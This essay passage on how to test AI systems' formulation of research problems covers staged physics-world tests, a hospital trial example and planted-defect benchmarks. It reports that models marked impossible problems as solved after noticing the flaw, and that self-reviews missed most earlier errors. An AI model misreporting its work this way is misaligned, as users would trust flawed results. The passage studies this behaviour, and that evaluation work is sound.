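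Each model worked through four stages in separate sessions. It inferred rules from the observations (induction), restated them with definitions and limits (formulation), predicted what would happen in new situations, and reviewed its own work for errors. Formulation here means stating a theory precisely, which is narrower than formulating a problem. In the first two worlds, Zhang also marked whether the rules formed an organized set. Each model made five attempts at each world, 15 per world in all:

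| World | Induction passed | Formulation passed | Prediction passed | Organization passed | Expected to pass all | Passed all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady push | 11 | 10 | 14 | 11 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Aristotle | 10 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Decay World | 7 | 4 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |

The expected figures come from multiplying each model's own pass rates, which assumes its failures are independent. They are close to the results, but this is weak evidence of independence because nine of the 12 full passes come from cases where a model failed at only one stage, and multiplication has to give the right answer in those cases.

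The models failed at different steps. In the steady-push world, Claude Opus 4.7 always found the rules but twice distorted them when restating them. GPT-5.5 got every rule right but organized them badly in three attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used ordinary physics during induction in four attempts. In Aristotle's world, most failures came from models using modern physics. In Decay World, none of 60 numerical predictions had the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size, often because the model reasoned from an unstated quantity resembling energy.

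In 22 of the 30 attempts with a mistake in the first three stages, the model's review reported no mistakes.

Each session starts from the model's own earlier text, so an error at one stage can still affect the marks for the next, although Zhang argues that splitting the work prevents this. But early failures didn't always lead to later ones. In one Decay World attempt, Gemini failed induction and formulation but got every prediction right.

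### Parts that depend on each other

So far, each part has had its own right answer, but in the hospital's problem the right answer for one part can depend on the others. Since some returns are good for the patient, the hospital might decide to judge the phone calls by deaths instead of returns. A call that sends a very sick patient back to the ward would then be a success, and it would be pointless to ask whether calls prevent returns.

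The new criterion also changes the scope. If calls might reduce deaths within thirty days from 4% to 3%, a trial would need about 5,300 patients in each group, or more than ten years of the hospital's discharges. A region that discharges 6,000 such patients a year could finish in two:

| Criterion | Own wards, two years | Whole region, two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer returns | Large enough | Larger than necessary |
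| Fewer deaths | Far too small | Large enough |

A new representation can also be a reason to reconsider the scope. A day-by-day model needs the date of every death, including deaths at home, which the hospital's charts don't record. The hospital would have to obtain regional records, which could also let it follow patients from other hospitals. It had limited the study to its own wards partly because it had no records from elsewhere.

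"Fewer deaths" would be the wrong success criterion in a test that fixes the scope at the hospital's own wards, but it could be the right one in a test that fixes the scope at the region. A system could get full marks for choosing a criterion to suit a given scope, and for choosing a scope to suit a given criterion, and still combine "fewer deaths" with "own wards" when it has to choose both.

### Planting a defect

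A tester can examine these connections by damaging one part of a sound formulation and asking a system to repair it. Yang and colleagues, in their framework for AI discovery, emphasize changing the part that is at fault. For example, if two explanations fit all the data, the study may need a different measurement rather than more explanations. If an improvement disappears on another split of the data, the scoring rule may be the problem.

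Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *IdeaAMBIG*. They collected 660 descriptions of research methods, each with one defect that would force a programmer to guess. They planted 497 of these defects by changing a single detail in a complete description. The other 163 were real gaps that people had found when trying to reproduce published work.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 16% of the real gaps when it also had to classify them. On a sample of 50, it found 40% when it didn't have to classify them. It was much better at acting on a gap than at finding one. Its request for the missing information was adequate in 13.6% of cases when it had to find the gap itself, and in 80.6% when Ma and colleagues pointed it out.

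Supplying the missing information raised the share of descriptions that were ready to implement from 14% to 98%. In another 20 cases with planted defects, it raised the share of programs that used the intended method from 30% to 90%. So the defects affected the results, and the model could repair them once it had the information.

A system can also notice a defect without reporting it properly. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) changed one fact in each of 30 mechanics problems to make the situation impossible. In one, a gauge shows the end of a beam moving down when the other data imply that it lifts off. Three recent models failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw and solved a corrected problem, but still marked the original as solved.

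Rejecting flawed problems is also partly separate from solving sound ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 sound problems and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7.

Most of these tests plant one defect at a time, which can mislead when a task has two. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes 58 planning tasks in which both the robots' positions and the grid layout were wrong. Correcting only the positions fixed 4 tasks, and correcting only the layout fixed 5 or 6, depending on the model. Correcting both raised accuracy on the benchmark by 16 to 17 percentage points, but a tester who tried one repair at a time might conclude that neither defect mattered much.

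In the hospital example, a tester could plant the mismatch between "fewer deaths" and "own wards". Going back to returns or extending the trial to the region would each be a good repair, but a marking scheme that accepts only the original wording would reject one of them. Running the repaired plan on simulated patients would avoid this, and would also show whether a system had fixed the mismatch but damaged something else.

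### One judgment or several?

Someone could object that formulation is a single judgment, and that splitting it destroys what the tester wants to measure. An experienced researcher considers scope while choosing a question, not afterwards, because a question is good partly because it comes with a feasible study and a clear test of success. On this view, completing somebody else's half-finished formulation is a different job from formulating a problem from the start.

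Cao and colleagues have some evidence that a model can do worse when it formulates a problem and solves it in separate steps. Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9% on the stories when it solved them directly, and 48.9% when it first wrote out the problem and then solved its own version. When they trained a copy specifically to write out the problem, the combined score fell to 20.8%. But that training may have been bad, and the smaller drop could come from details lost between the two steps. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear loss when they split an agent's work between a researcher and a coder, though they supplied the problem themselves.

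Even if the objection is right, a failed part can still explain why the whole failed. The hospital's plan may be one judgment, but if it ignores deaths at home, it fails because of a flaw that somebody can name and fix. An overall score doesn't identify the flaw. For example, the steady-push and Aristotelian worlds both had 6 full passes out of 15, for quite different reasons.

Model rankings also vary somewhat from one part to another. No model led on both subtasks of StatFormBench, which are choosing a statistical method and choosing variables. In *ARE-bench* (2026), which takes its tasks from real research sessions, GPT-6.1 Sol led five of seven stages, but Claude Opus 5.5 was best at design. Kimi K3 came third at coding and last at writing.

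However, a faulty part may not have caused the failure, since GPT-5 correctly answered more than half of the problems it had formulated wrongly. To establish the cause, the tester has to repair the part and run the rest again. In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a research project in seven stages, from reading the literature to writing the paper. Three AI systems carried out the whole project, then did each stage separately, starting from material based on a published paper.

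The systems scored 12 to 21 points higher overall when they did the stages separately, and their scores for running experiments rose by 19 to 31 points. Much of their apparent weakness at experiments therefore came from earlier stages. This supports testing the parts separately to diagnose weaknesses, but it also means that separate scores overstate how well a system would do on a whole project. The comparison covers one project, with two runs per system.

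Three kinds of evidence would help decide between the objection and the reply:

1. How often the best choice for one part changes when the others change. A tester could write two versions of each of the hospital's five parts, giving 32 complete formulations, and compare them in a simulation. If the same version of a part nearly always wins, separate tests are reasonable. If the winner often changes, a part score mostly measures how well a system fits in with the tester's other choices.
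2. Whether systems make the same decisions alone as they do within a whole formulation. The tester could take each part from a complete attempt and compare it with the same system's answer on the separate test.
3. Whether part scores predict complete formulations by new systems better than a general test of problem solving does. Across Yang and Wang's 14 models, solving sound problems and rejecting flawed ones had a rank correlation of 0.70, so general ability may account for much of both. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, and a convincing comparison would need many more systems.

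None of the studies here has run the first test on all five parts. Until someone does, it is reasonable to use part scores to find out why a formulation failed, but not to average them into a score for formulation as a whole. The simulation would take little effort for scope, representation, success criteria and stopping rules. Comparing two questions would be harder, because someone would first have to decide how much each answer is worth.
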